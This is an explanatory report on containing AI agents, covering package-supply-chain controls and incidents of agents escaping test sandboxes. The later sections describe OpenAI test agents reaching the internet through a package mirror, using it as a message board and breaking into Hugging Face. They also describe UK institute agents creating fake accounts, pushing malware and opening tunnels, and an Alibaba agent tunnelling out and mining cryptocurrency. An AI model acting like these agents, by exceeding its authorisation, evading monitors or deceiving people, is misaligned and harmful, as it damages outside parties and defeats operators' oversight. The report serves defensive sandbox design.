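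A delay only helps if somebody discovers the malware in the meantime. Help Net Security's *Self-spreading npm malware targets developers in new supply chain attack* (2026) describes packages that waited 48 to 96 hours on developers' machines before starting their second stage. Arghire's *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (2026) reports on attackers who had been publishing malicious packages since August 2023. A week's wait also does nothing against an invented name that an attacker registered months ago.

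Disabling install scripts stops a package from running code during installation. npm version 12 does this by default. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) explains that developers can approve the scripts of particular packages, and that version 12 also blocks dependencies from Git repositories and other web addresses unless the user allows them. Previously, a Git dependency could run code even when the user had turned scripts off. The main drawback is that packages with compiled components may not work until somebody approves their scripts. Those approvals are stored in package.json, which coding agents routinely edit, so a person should check changes to it.

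Blocking install scripts doesn't stop a package's code from running when a program loads it. In the packages that Help Net Security describes, the theft started at that point. A human developer might install a library hours before first using it, but an agent typically runs the tests seconds after installing, so for agents the block delays malicious code very little. It is still worth having because many packages in a dependency set never load during a given task.

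A curated mirror offers only packages that the organisation has approved. An invented name produces an error there even if an attacker has registered it on the public registry, provided the mirror never falls back on that registry when it lacks a package. Churilov cites a 2021 disclosure by Birsan, which showed that an installer could silently replace a company's internal package with a public one of the same name. A mirror can also keep malware after the public registry has deleted it, so CISA told organisations to search their stored copies for the bad Axios versions. An agent can also attack the mirror itself, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 with a package service that had internet access.

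In the strictest arrangement, the agent installs nothing. The operator prepares an image, a stored copy of a complete software environment, and every sandbox starts from it without access to any registry. However, any malware in the packages installed when building the image will be in every sandbox. It is safer to build images on a machine that holds no valuable credentials. Operators also have to rebuild images regularly, or known flaws accumulate.

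### Why registry access should be read-only

Some operators let an agent contact package registries and almost nothing else. Docker's *Network policies* gives an example that permits the npm, PyPI and RubyGems domains and GitHub.

Registries accept uploads as well as downloads, as GitHub does. An agent with a publishing token could put a company's source code into a public package, and so could malware that the agent had installed. The agent could also publish faulty or malicious code that strangers then install, as happened when one of Anthropic's models uploaded a package to PyPI during a test. Shai-Hulud, a 2025 worm from the same family as ChainDrop, spread this way. CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025) describes how it logged in to npm with a developer's stolen credentials and published infected versions of other packages. It reached over 500 packages.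 Read-only access to the registry would have stopped the worm from publishing from a victim's machine, although it also uploaded credentials to GitHub.

Domain rules are a poor way to enforce read-only access. npm uses the same domain for downloads and uploads. PyPI has a separate domain for uploads, but the pattern in Docker's example, `*.pypi.org`, covers it. Under Docker's matching rules, that pattern doesn't cover pypi.org itself, so the example allows PyPI's upload address but blocks the index where pip looks up packages. An operator should list the exact download addresses and have a decrypting proxy refuse every HTTP method except those for reading. This stops npm's built-in check for known vulnerabilities from working, because the check sends the list of installed packages to the registry.

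Publishing tokens should also stay out of the sandbox. npm is making stolen tokens less useful. GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) announces that from about January 2027, tokens that skip two-factor authentication will only be able to submit releases for a person to approve, not publish them directly.

A mirror that serves packages only from its own storage also stops an agent from passing data to outsiders in the names of the packages it requests.

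### One missing library under each control

Suppose an online shop shows some customers' photos sideways. The agent finds that the fix needs a library that reads the orientation stored in each photo. The library is on npm and installs 12 other packages, one of which compiles a component during installation. The library's latest release came out yesterday, and the company's curated set doesn't include the library.

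The table compares the controls one at a time. The first four entries are for an agent that can use the public registry. The times are illustrative and are for a company whose reviewers answer within two working days and that rebuilds its image once a week.

| Control | Delay | Main risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Minutes, if the developer is there | The developer judges one name and gets 13 packages |
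| Pinning with checksums | Time to review 13 new lockfile entries | One of the chosen versions may already be malicious |
| Seven-day wait | None if an older release works, otherwise six days | Malware that nobody has noticed within a week |
| No install scripts | Minutes, to approve the one script the library needs | Code that runs when the tests load the library |
| Curated mirror | Up to two working days | A mistake by the reviewers |
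| Prepared image | Up to two working days, then up to a week for the next image | The same mistake, now in every sandbox |

The first four controls work well together and would probably let the agent finish the same day. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates responses to software flaws, recommends having npm write the lockfile without running any scripts. The developer can do this to see all 13 packages before any of their code runs. With the waiting period on, the list would contain last month's release instead of yesterday's.

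With the mirror or the image, the agent gets an error and may look for a workaround, like the agents that Davidovich and colleagues tested. A workaround could be fine here, because reading a photo's orientation takes a fairly short function, which the agent can write and a developer can check. If the missing library did encryption, a home-made version would be much riskier than a two-day wait. The operator can make a bad substitute less likely by using the mirror's error message to tell the agent that the package needs approval and how to request it.

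Whether the wait is worth it depends mostly on what else is in the sandbox. If it holds only the shop's public website code and no credentials, a malicious package could steal little, and the four lighter controls are probably enough. If the agent also has customer records or the keys to the live site, it is worth waiting two days for somebody to examine the 13 packages written by strangers first.

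## The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of July 2026: a package mirror that led to the internet

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had blocked the agents' direct access to the internet but let them install software from an internal package mirror, and they reached the internet through it.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each task names a software flaw that the agent must use to retrieve a secret string called a flag. OpenAI ran the test without the safeguards that stop its commercial models from hacking, because it wanted to measure the models' full ability. Most of the malicious activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never meant to release. The rest, about 5%, came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to customers,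 according to The Indian Express's *How did OpenAI's agent swarm hack Hugging Face*.

### What OpenAI had built

OpenAI gave each run its own container, with tools such as a command line, Python, a browser and a package installer. It controlled the container's network access separately, with rules that depended on the workload. Some runs were meant to have no internet access, while others needed packages or limited browsing.

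No container was supposed to contact a public registry. Containers installed software from the internal mirror, which ran a commercial product called Artifactory and fetched packages from outside when it needed them. This reduced the agents' contact with the internet and made installation more reliable. For some workloads, OpenAI also provided a web cache, a service through which agents could read internet content under centrally enforced rules. The intended routes looked like this:

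```
agent → package mirror → public package registries
agent → web cache → web content (some workloads only)
```

The design relied on a permitted internal service not becoming a route out. But the mirror was in the same position as A in the earlier diagram, and its own software controlled which requests it passed on. Agents found previously unknown flaws in that software and used them to reach the internet over the mirror's connection.

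OpenAI had put a lot of work into the sandbox itself. On 1 July one of its engineers, Abhishek Bhardwaj, gave a public talk recommending small virtual machines for running agents. The Stack reports that he warned of models trying to take over their machines in an "overzealous" attempt to help. A virtual machine makes it harder for an agent to attack the host, but it doesn't protect a service the agent is allowed to contact.

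On 9 July an agent took control of the virtual machine around its container and tried to connect to the internet directly. OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked the connection, but the agent then reached the internet through the package mirror. The rule against direct access had worked even though the agent controlled the virtual machine, so making that rule stricter would not have been enough to contain the agent.

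### Two months of warning signs

The trouble began with ordinary training tasks that lacked something the agent needed. On 8 May, OpenAI gave an agent a spreadsheet task that linked to files on Google Drive, although the agent had no internet access. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. The agent tried and failed to reach outside resources through the package mirror, but it wrote a file to the mirror in the process. On 12 May, an agent missing a different file left a note in the mirror for other agents. From the next day on, more agents found such notes, and agents came to use the mirror as a message board.

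OpenAI had given the agents a shared credential for the mirror so that they could install packages. The same credential let them leave notes without exploiting a flaw.

By 26 May agents were also reaching the internet through the mirror. Around that time, a team inside OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and noticed internet access that the rules forbade. The web cache was meant for reading the web, but it also passed on requests that changed data on other sites. On 26 May agents used it to upload data to Hugging Face with other people's login tokens, which they had found exposed online. OpenAI has no evidence that this led to the July break-in.

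*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates the start of the persistent model's training to 11 June, based on a talk that OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference. The model therefore trained while the message board and the route to the internet were both open. OpenAI later reviewed the model's chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes as it works, and found that attempts to probe infrastructure outside the task became more common over one of the training runs that contributed to the model. Some of these attempts earned a reward, which makes a model more likely to repeat them.

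On 26 June agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator control of the mirror. The next day a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to a port sweep, a scan of many machines for services that accept connections. Responders traced the sweep to ExploitGym and found that the agents were using the mirror both as a message board and as a route into the rest of the network. The on-call staff still advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI gives no reason for this advice, but a hacking test produces suspicious traffic even when it goes as planned, which may have made the alert easier to dismiss.

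Late on 4 July the agents' traffic overloaded the mirror, and it stopped working. While restoring it on 5 July, responders found signs that somebody had administrator control. They took the mirror offline and revoked the agents' credentials. Over that day and the next, OpenAI rebuilt the mirror, removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the vulnerable functions and restricted the kinds of request agents could send. It also reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes Artifactory. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

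The rebuilt mirror came online early on 6 July. Just after midnight on 8 July, an agent used it to reach an outside website. OpenAI had fixed the flaw it knew about, but the mirror was still connected to the internet and the agents could still access it.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* concludes that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI accepts that some of them could have led to an earlier response. It also says that its incident response leaders did not recognise in early July how significant the communication between agents was.

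### From the second escape to containment

| Date in July (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 | Agents reach the internet through the rebuilt mirror and start a new message board in it |
| 10 | An agent finds 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and shares them with other agents |
| 11 | Agents run their own commands on a Hugging Face server for the first time |
| 12 | Agents gain administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure |
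| 13 | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
| 16 | Hugging Face announces that it has had a break-in |
| 19 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity around the mirror, and staff begin stopping the ExploitGym runs |
| 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in and informs Hugging Face |
| 21 | OpenAI discloses its role publicly |

OpenAI learned of the connection almost by accident. On 17 July it had contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on another company's service, and reported them so Hugging Face could replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because its attacker had taken them. By then it had also contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder.

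The alert on 19 July came at 12:03, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. In between, agents exploited a publicly known flaw in the Linux kernel to take over a machine in OpenAI's infrastructure. They also used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from the company's central store. These included credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert.

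On 20 July, in its first containment measures, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running and initially denied all outbound network access to workloads in the research environment. Responders disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages in the mirror, and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. OpenAI then cut the agents' access to the mirror and later removed the mirror from the environment. It also began requiring every workload there to run inside a small virtual machine.

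By 25 July OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the persistent model and of models derived from it. Four days later it shut down another version from the same family, which it had missed because that version was rarely used. After these emergency steps, OpenAI redesigned its research network more thoroughly.

### The extent of the damage

At Hugging Face, the agents ran their own code on 41 production servers, which handle datasets for the public site. They gained full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They also obtained production credentials and some internal data. They went from running code on one server to administrator-level access across several clusters (groups of machines managed together) in less than 13 hours. Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's summary of its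 forensic analysis.

SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, citing NBC News, reports that Hugging Face found the agents had accessed five customer datasets but had not affected other models, applications or software packages. This limited the harm considerably, because many developers download models and code from the site and could have spread any tampering. The agents did submit a draft change to one of Hugging Face's private code repositories, but it was closed without becoming part of the product.

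The agents also took over a container that a customer of Modal, a cloud company, had left open to the public. They used it to relay traffic. Modal says its own platform remained secure. At another company, which OpenAI does not name, the agents used one customer's exposed credentials to store files. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data.

The mirror could have become a way to attack other workloads. Agents replaced a trusted software image in the mirror's storage with one of their own, so any workload that requested the trusted image might have received the replacement. OpenAI found no evidence that any workload ran it.

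### Tasks that no model had solved

ExploitGym has 898 tasks. OpenAI reviewed many attempts by different models and found 198 tasks (22%) that no model had solved. Yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

Some of the 198 tasks may just be very hard, but others seem impossible. The test's creators had warned that some might be, since it can be hard to tell whether a flaw in a program can support a working attack. Ben Bernstein of the security company Huntress considers the roughly 200 impossible tasks the most notable detail of the incident, and says in TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach* that they essentially triggered it.

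The figures partly support Bernstein. Agents stuck on a task also tend to work for longer, and OpenAI found that agents allowed more reasoning were more likely to join the message board, so the effects of difficulty and working time are hard to separate here. Whichever matters more, removing the 198 tasks would probably have kept most of these agents away from the board. It would not have prevented the events of May, which began with a spreadsheet and a missing file. OpenAI says that at the scale of its training runs, it cannot ensure that every task is solvable in the intended way.

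### METR's investigation

OpenAI invited outside researchers to study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on their six days of work at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra are from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They had about 1,300 transcripts of individual runs, including the agents' reasoning, and a copy of the main message board.

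About 1,200 agents used the board between 8 and 13 July and left more than 70,000 messages and files there. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, so most never joined the board. But of 533 agents active on the board when the attack began, over 90% soon took part, even though they acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task.

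The investigators disagree with OpenAI about the motive. OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to cheat by stealing the test solutions, and Hugging Face also concluded that the attackers were after answers. Wijk and colleagues found that within hours of the board's creation, agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. In their reasoning, however, the agents assumed that the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained it. They mainly searched Hugging Face for information about the scorer, so that they could make a flag look legitimately earned. OpenAI's version of the test contained no such check, so the agents could have submitted their flags and passed.

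METR's account of the motive seems better supported because it draws on the agents' reasoning during the attack. Hugging Face's records can show which files the agents took, but agents could want a private file of test data either for its answers or for clues about the scorer. The motive also affects which remedies would help. If the agents had only wanted answers, keeping answers off public sites would have removed most of their reason to leave, but agents looking for clues about a scorer could search almost anywhere.

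The scoring rule offers a related explanation. Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and two co-authors found that an agent received the same failing mark whether it admitted defeat or was caught cheating by the scorer, as Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face* relays from Fortune. An agent with an impossible task therefore lost nothing by trying to cheat. Knox says this is probably one reason for the behaviour. His explanation fits METR's account, in which agents took great care to avoid disqualification but had little to lose if they failed.

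OpenAI set the period that METR's investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the published text. The investigators say that, apart from the removals they note, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. Their investigation did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, and they did not check OpenAI's own report, which they had not seen before publication. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

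They needed that access because the transcripts were far too long for three people to read. They gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes their warning that if the model had lied, "we are not confident we would have detected it". Agents had also falsified parts of at least 96 transcripts, though the cases the investigators noticed were small tests. The classification of what each agent was doing is therefore less certain than the counts of agents and messages, which are good estimates.

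### Whether the agents needed a live mirror

Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of the security company LangGuard AI, told The Stack in July that the agents' access to a caching proxy was "entirely unnecessary" for downloading software. In his view, an agent should send a request to people or other agents outside the sandbox, who then put the package in a read-only location. He added that high-security tests normally use a data diode, a device that physically lets data flow in only one direction.

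Marius Horatau, a security engineer, makes a similar criticism in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* (2026). He blames a shared component with network access that every agent could reach. He points out that designers of modern sandboxes, such as those in web browsers, assume that an attacker will eventually break the sandbox, and they plan for what happens next.

A read-only store would have closed the route that the agents used in July, because it needs no internet connection. The agents also couldn't have left notes in it, so they would have needed another place for their message board. If the operator supplies the packages as a read-only disk, there is no server to attack. OpenAI removed the mirror from this environment after the break-in, which supports Keirstead on this point.

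For ExploitGym, the drawback seems acceptable because the test has a fixed set of tasks, so staff could collect most of the necessary software in advance. Training is harder because OpenAI uses a huge number of varied tasks, and people could not answer every request for a package during a run. Keirstead would let other agents do this work, but those agents would need internet access and would read requests written by the agents inside, so OpenAI would have to protect them as carefully as the mirror.

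A stricter boundary could also create more unsolvable tasks like the ones that started the trouble. OpenAI found that agents probed their surroundings most often when the tools or internet access they expected were missing or broken. If an operator replaces a live mirror with a fixed store and doesn't check that each task is still solvable, more agents will get stuck and look for a way out, though they would have fewer ways to get out. The operator should therefore retest the tasks under the new limits.

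The store would not have closed every route. In May agents misused the web cache, which they could have done without the mirror. Their breakout on 19 July, from the mirror's container into the surrounding cloud systems, did depend on it. Keirstead is right about the main cause, but his remedy would need similar limits on every other service the agents could contact.

### Unknown flaws and the shared credential

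OpenAI's explanation puts more weight on the "previously unknown vulnerabilities" in its supporting software. This is accurate and partly excuses the company, since nobody can fix an unknown flaw. But the excuse is weaker because OpenAI knew by 6 July that agents had found one new flaw in the mirror and used it to take the mirror over. It fixed that flaw and let similar agents back in the next day, with the mirror still connected to the internet. The agents soon found other flaws. A design that is safe only if a complicated piece of software has no undiscovered flaws is a poor choice for testing how well models can find them.

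Many of the important steps did not require a previously unknown flaw. The agents created their first message board with the permissions OpenAI had given them. They entered Hugging Face's site with credentials that users had accidentally published. Part of the attack on OpenAI's systems used a kernel flaw that was already public.

The shared credential made things worse. An administrator could not withdraw one agent's access without affecting the others, and notes written with the same credential would be harder to trace to a particular run. On 26 June, agents also used it as the starting point for gaining administrator control. But it was not the decisive weakness, because agents set up another message board on 8 July, after OpenAI had removed the credential from new workloads on 5 and 6 July. Wijk and colleagues explain that the agents could do this with the minimal permissions needed to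 install packages, and that Artifactory isn't designed to keep its users' activity separate. Separate credentials would have helped investigators more than they would have hindered the agents.

### What the production safeguards might have changed

OpenAI also stresses that the models ran without the protections its customers' agents have. After the incident, it built a test that measures how often a model working on ExploitGym attacks infrastructure outside its task. It used the test to compare the simple instructions it normally gives research models with the full production setup for Codex, which includes standing instructions to stay within bounds. In preliminary experiments, the production setup could cut the rate of such attacks to less than 1% of the baseline.

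This is a large effect for a cheap measure. It suggests that OpenAI could have reduced the risk by adding a few paragraphs of instructions, perhaps without making the test much less informative about hacking ability. But the result leaves several things open:

- The figure is a ratio. OpenAI does not give the baseline rate, so nobody outside the company can work out how many attacks would remain.
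- OpenAI does not name the model it tested. It told METR's investigators that the persistent model was no longer available even to its own researchers, so the result may not apply to the model that did most of the damage.
- OpenAI describes no message board in the new test, although it considers messages from other agents one of the causes of the incident. An agent that stays within bounds on its own might behave differently after reading that hundreds of others have not.

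The number of agents also matters. If the same ratio applied to the 1,200 agents on the message board, up to 12 would remain. That could be enough, because one agent started the main board and one found the first way into Hugging Face's servers. The others learned from their posts.

Even a much better result would not show that the boundary was sound, because instructions affect how often a model tries to get out, not whether the mirror can withstand an attempt. OpenAI will also want to keep running some tests with safeguards off to learn what its models can do without them, and the network controls have to hold during those tests.

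### Alerts and the decision to continue

Before OpenAI published its technical report, Keirstead also complained that nobody seemed to be monitoring the environment. The report shows that monitoring tools raised alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, the first of them two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face began. The main failure was in the response, since staff understood much of what the agents were doing and let the run continue.

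OpenAI says its current chain-of-thought monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That may be true, but OpenAI refined its detection methods after studying this incident, so they should do well on it. An earlier alert also helps only if somebody stops the run. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause the activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. That rule would probably have stopped the run of 27 June.

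California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" on the grounds that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

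OpenAI's own report attributes the incident to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", but the complaint says OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these are incidents the company reported itself, not confirmed attacks, and that no court has ruled on the claims. Whatever a court decides, OpenAI had evidence by 6 July that its agents could take over the mirror and use it to reach places they were not supposed to. It may not have been able to foresee an attack on Hugging Face in particular, but it had good reason to expect another escape.

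## Agents that set up servers, accounts and tunnels without being asked

On 25 July 2026, four days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face break-in, the UK AI Security Institute started a hacking test of its own. The institute, a government body that examines advanced AI models, gave its agents open access to the internet. Over the next three days, without being asked, some of them registered accounts with outside companies, published code under invented names and made their test machines reachable from the internet.

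### The institute's tests

The agents worked on two cyber ranges, simulated company networks for practising attacks. OpenAI (2026) describes the task as breaking into three connected environments and retrieving a flag, much as in ExploitGym. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 122 runs with seven models, including 43 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol.

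Each agent ran in a virtual machine that separated it from the institute's other systems. The institute left internet access on so agents could download tools and work under conditions close to a human attacker's. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous requests, to measure the models' full ability. Willison considered the outcome "entirely unsurprising" given these two choices, but he was surprised that the institute had used no network sandbox.

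Agents took 19 actions outside the scope of the test, across 10 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in 1 of its 35 runs. These rates are not good estimates of how often either model would do this elsewhere, partly because some agents found and reused what others had left online, so the runs were not independent.

Most of the 19 actions were part of one effort by a Mythos 5 agent. It could not find a way into the simulated network, so it searched GitHub for names connected with the exercise. It found an unrelated project with a matching keyword and mistook two real developers for part of the test. The agent then opened several GitHub accounts, proposed a code change containing hidden malware, and used one of the accounts to pose as an independent reviewer and vouch for the change. Another GitHub user warned that the code was malicious, and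 the maintainer rejected it. The run lasted more than 30 hours, according to Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script*, a company blog post that summarises the institute's technical report.

Chaos Labs reports that in a different run, a Mythos 5 agent created 145 code repositories and four organisations on GitHub. Some of its code ran in at least 53 of the containers that Dependabot uses to check for updates. GitHub builds those containers to run untrusted code, so running code there does not mean the agent broke into GitHub itself.

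GPT-5.6 Sol's run began with a GitHub access token that a Mythos 5 agent had left on a public page. GPT-5.6 Sol used the token and then registered accounts with outside DNS and tunnelling providers. A tunnelling service gives a machine on a private network a public address and passes internet traffic to it. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026) reports that there were six providers and that GPT-5.6 Sol got past four CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to keep automated programs from signing up.

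The model used one such service to expose a DNS server on its test machine to the internet. The server held attack code meant for software on the range. The setup did not work, and OpenAI knows of no outside system that contacted it. Four runs of another model, Mythos 5, also exposed attack tools through tunnels, iTnews reports.

The institute found out on the morning of 28 July, when its general security monitoring detected data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Nobody had set up a system to watch the test as it ran. The institute stopped every run and isolated the machines within about an hour. It has found no resulting harm to anyone outside, but acknowledges that in several cases this depended on people being alert rather than on a technical barrier.

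### Whether the agents broke a rule

The prompt listed the networks that agents were allowed to attack and several systems that they were not. It did not specify what they could use the internet for and did not forbid deceiving people. In some runs, it wrongly listed the intended way in as off-limits, which made the task look impossible. The institute thinks this error contributed to the agents' behavior, but agents behaved the same way in some runs with correct instructions.

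Based on the prompt the institute published, the security writer Schneier (2026) concludes in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* that the models found loopholes in the rules without breaking any. His conclusion fits the accounts and tunnels well, since the prompt had no rule about either. It fits the attack on the developers less well, because the institute had authorised attacks only on the simulated networks. The agent may have misjudged where the exercise ended, though. In its reasoning, it thought it likely that "GitHub is genuinely real", but it kept treating the two developers as part of the scenario. The institute says its evidence about what the agent believed is mixed.

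OpenAI's experiments with its production instructions suggest that a clearer prompt would probably have prevented some of this. But a default-deny proxy, unlike a prompt, blocks tunnelling services even if nobody thought of them beforehand.

Newer models have done better in follow-up work. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree on whether this is because training has improved the models or because the models recognise that they are being tested. If they do recognise the tests, their good behaviour in them is weak evidence of how they would behave in ordinary work, and an operator would be unwise to loosen network rules because of it.

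### A tunnel and a mining program during training

An earlier case occurred during training, when no one had told the agent to attack anything. *Let It Flow* (2025) introduces ROME, an open model for coding and similar work. Its developers trained it on Alibaba's cloud, partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's successful attempts at tasks.

Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers. Some looked like attempts to reach internal systems, and some traffic resembled cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a misconfigured rule for outgoing traffic or an intruder. But the violations kept returning at irregular times across several runs, so the team compared the times of the alerts with its training records. The suspicious traffic occurred during episodes when the agent was calling tools and running code, and the team found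 in the logs that the model had started the commands responsible.

In the most striking instance, the agent opened a reverse SSH tunnel from a cloud machine to an outside address. This kind of tunnel lets the outside computer send commands back through a connection opened from the inside. The agent also diverted some of the graphics processors meant for training to cryptocurrency mining. Neither action was requested in any task prompt or needed for the tasks.

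The matching logs are fairly good evidence that the agent ran these commands, but why it ran them is much less certain. *Let It Flow* calls the behaviour an "instrumental side effect" of reinforcement learning, meaning that while learning to finish tasks, the agent picked up steps that looked useful for finishing them. A tunnel could conceivably help with a task that lacks a file, but it is hard to see how mining would. The account doesn't report how often this happened, who would have received the money, or what the agent had read and installed beforehand. Even if the task prompts didn't cause the behaviour, a planted instruction or a malicious package could have.

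The team responded mainly with training data. It sorted the problems it found in its logs into categories and built a system that hides security traps in ordinary tasks. In one kind of trap, the agent could take a shortcut by changing protected system files. The team then produced example solutions that avoid the traps and used them in later training. Its account of the incident includes no measurement of how much this helped.

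The paper also states that ROCK, the system that runs the team's sandboxes, gives each sandbox its own policy on outgoing connections. Its account of the incident doesn't explain whether such policies were in force when the agent opened the tunnel or, if they were, why they failed. This is the more important omission, because a model trained on good examples may still open a tunnel occasionally, and over a million training episodes even a rare failure will occur.

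### What the agents gained

A tunnel is much riskier than an ordinary web request because it lets outsiders start the exchange, and many networks block incoming connections but allow outgoing ones. In the Alibaba case, anyone controlling the outside computer could have sent commands to a machine inside the training system while the tunnel was open.

Accounts outlast the machine that created them. GPT-5.6 Sol's exposed DNS server disappeared with its test machine when the evaluation ended. The repositories and messages on GitHub did not, and the institute needed GitHub's help to remove them and to notify the users whom the agent had contacted. (OpenAI's agents had likewise left files with an outside company in July, besides using another company's customer as a relay.)

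An account also gives an agent an identity. The second account looked like another person who had checked the malicious code change to the developer who received it. The agent could not have created that impression with a single request, however it was worded.

Finally, a shared account can connect agents that the operator meant to keep apart. The institute had put each agent in a separate virtual machine, but all of them could reach GitHub. After the Mythos 5 agent published its token, agents in other runs found it, took over the same GitHub account and used a repository there as a message board. GPT-5.6 Sol, made by a different company, got its token this way.

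*Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* (2026) describes how an agent could use stolen cloud credentials to get computing power, networks of proxies to avoid detection and shutdown, and additional copies of itself to improve its abilities. The July tests included small-scale versions of the first two, with a reused token and traffic through Tor. Neither the institute nor the Alibaba team reports an agent that copied itself to another machine.

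### How close agents are to running on their own machines

The institute had been measuring the skills this requires before its July tests. RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks that its researchers published in April 2025, divides self-replication into obtaining resources, copying out a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), installing them on new computers and keeping them running there. The tasks on obtaining resources included renting a server from a cloud company and passing the identity checks that financial firms require. Agents could start servers but struggled with the identity checks. The best model of the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a more than 50% chance of succeeding within ten attempts in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks.

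The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* later found that models' success rate on its self-replication tests rose from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025, and that models could now pass simplified identity checks. The tests covered separate, simplified tasks in a controlled setting. To replicate in the real world, a model would have to complete a series of these tasks undetected, which the institute judged models could not yet do.

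Those models are now well behind the best available, and the July tests offer some newer evidence from real services. GPT-5.6 Sol's accounts at six providers show that ordinary sign-up checks are a weak obstacle. However, a CAPTCHA is far easier to pass than a passport check, and no report of the incident mentions an agent paying for a server. The agents went unnoticed for up to three days, but no one was watching them live, and one was finally detected because it used Tor to avoid GitHub's restrictions. A competent human attacker might have made the same mistake. These results make it less safe to assume that a model trying to keep itself running outside its developer's control would fail at the first registration form, but they don't show that it could succeed.

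### What the operator can control

The simplest precaution is to keep cloud credentials and payment details out of the agent's environment, which makes it hard for the agent to rent anything that costs money. This is worth doing everywhere, but it would have changed little in July, because GitHub accounts are free and GPT-5.6 Sol got its token from another agent. The operator also has to check for credentials it didn't mean to supply, such as those a cloud machine can fetch from its internal configuration address.

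If an agent needs a cloud account, the operator can give it a separate one that contains nothing else. The agent then can't reach the company's live site or customer data, and closing the account shuts down everything in it. The operator can also set a spending limit and allow servers in only one or two regions, so that nobody overlooks a machine in a region the company never uses. Some cloud budgets only send a warning, often hours late, so a limit on the number and size of machines is more dependable. Spending limits should also cover all providers together, because with Stripe's default cap of $100 a month for each provider, an agent with paid accounts at six providers could spend $600 a month.

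Requiring human approval for each new host should cause less approval fatigue than requiring it for each command, because most agents rarely need a new host. The request should state the host's size, location, whether outsiders can reach it and when it will be deleted. Approval only works if the agent has no other way to create a host, and an agent with open internet access has many other ways.

To keep an agent's machines unreachable from outside, the operator has to refuse them public addresses and also restrict their outgoing connections. A rule against incoming connections would not have stopped the tunnels in either case, because a tunnel starts as an outgoing connection. Of all these controls, a default-deny allowlist that leaves out tunnelling services would have made the most difference. It would have stopped the tunnels in the institute's tests and probably the Alibaba agent's tunnel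 too. It would also have made the mining pointless, because a mining program normally needs to contact an outside server to earn anything.

The operator sets all of these, although it relies on the cloud company to enforce the limits on an account. It has no say over identity checks at other companies, such as GitHub, tunnelling services and hosting firms. A provider could stop many agents by requiring a payment card or an identity document before it gives anyone a public address, but this would also drive away students and people with good reasons to stay anonymous. A provider that earns money from easy sign-ups has little incentive to be the first to do this. An operator should therefore plan as if these checks did not exist.

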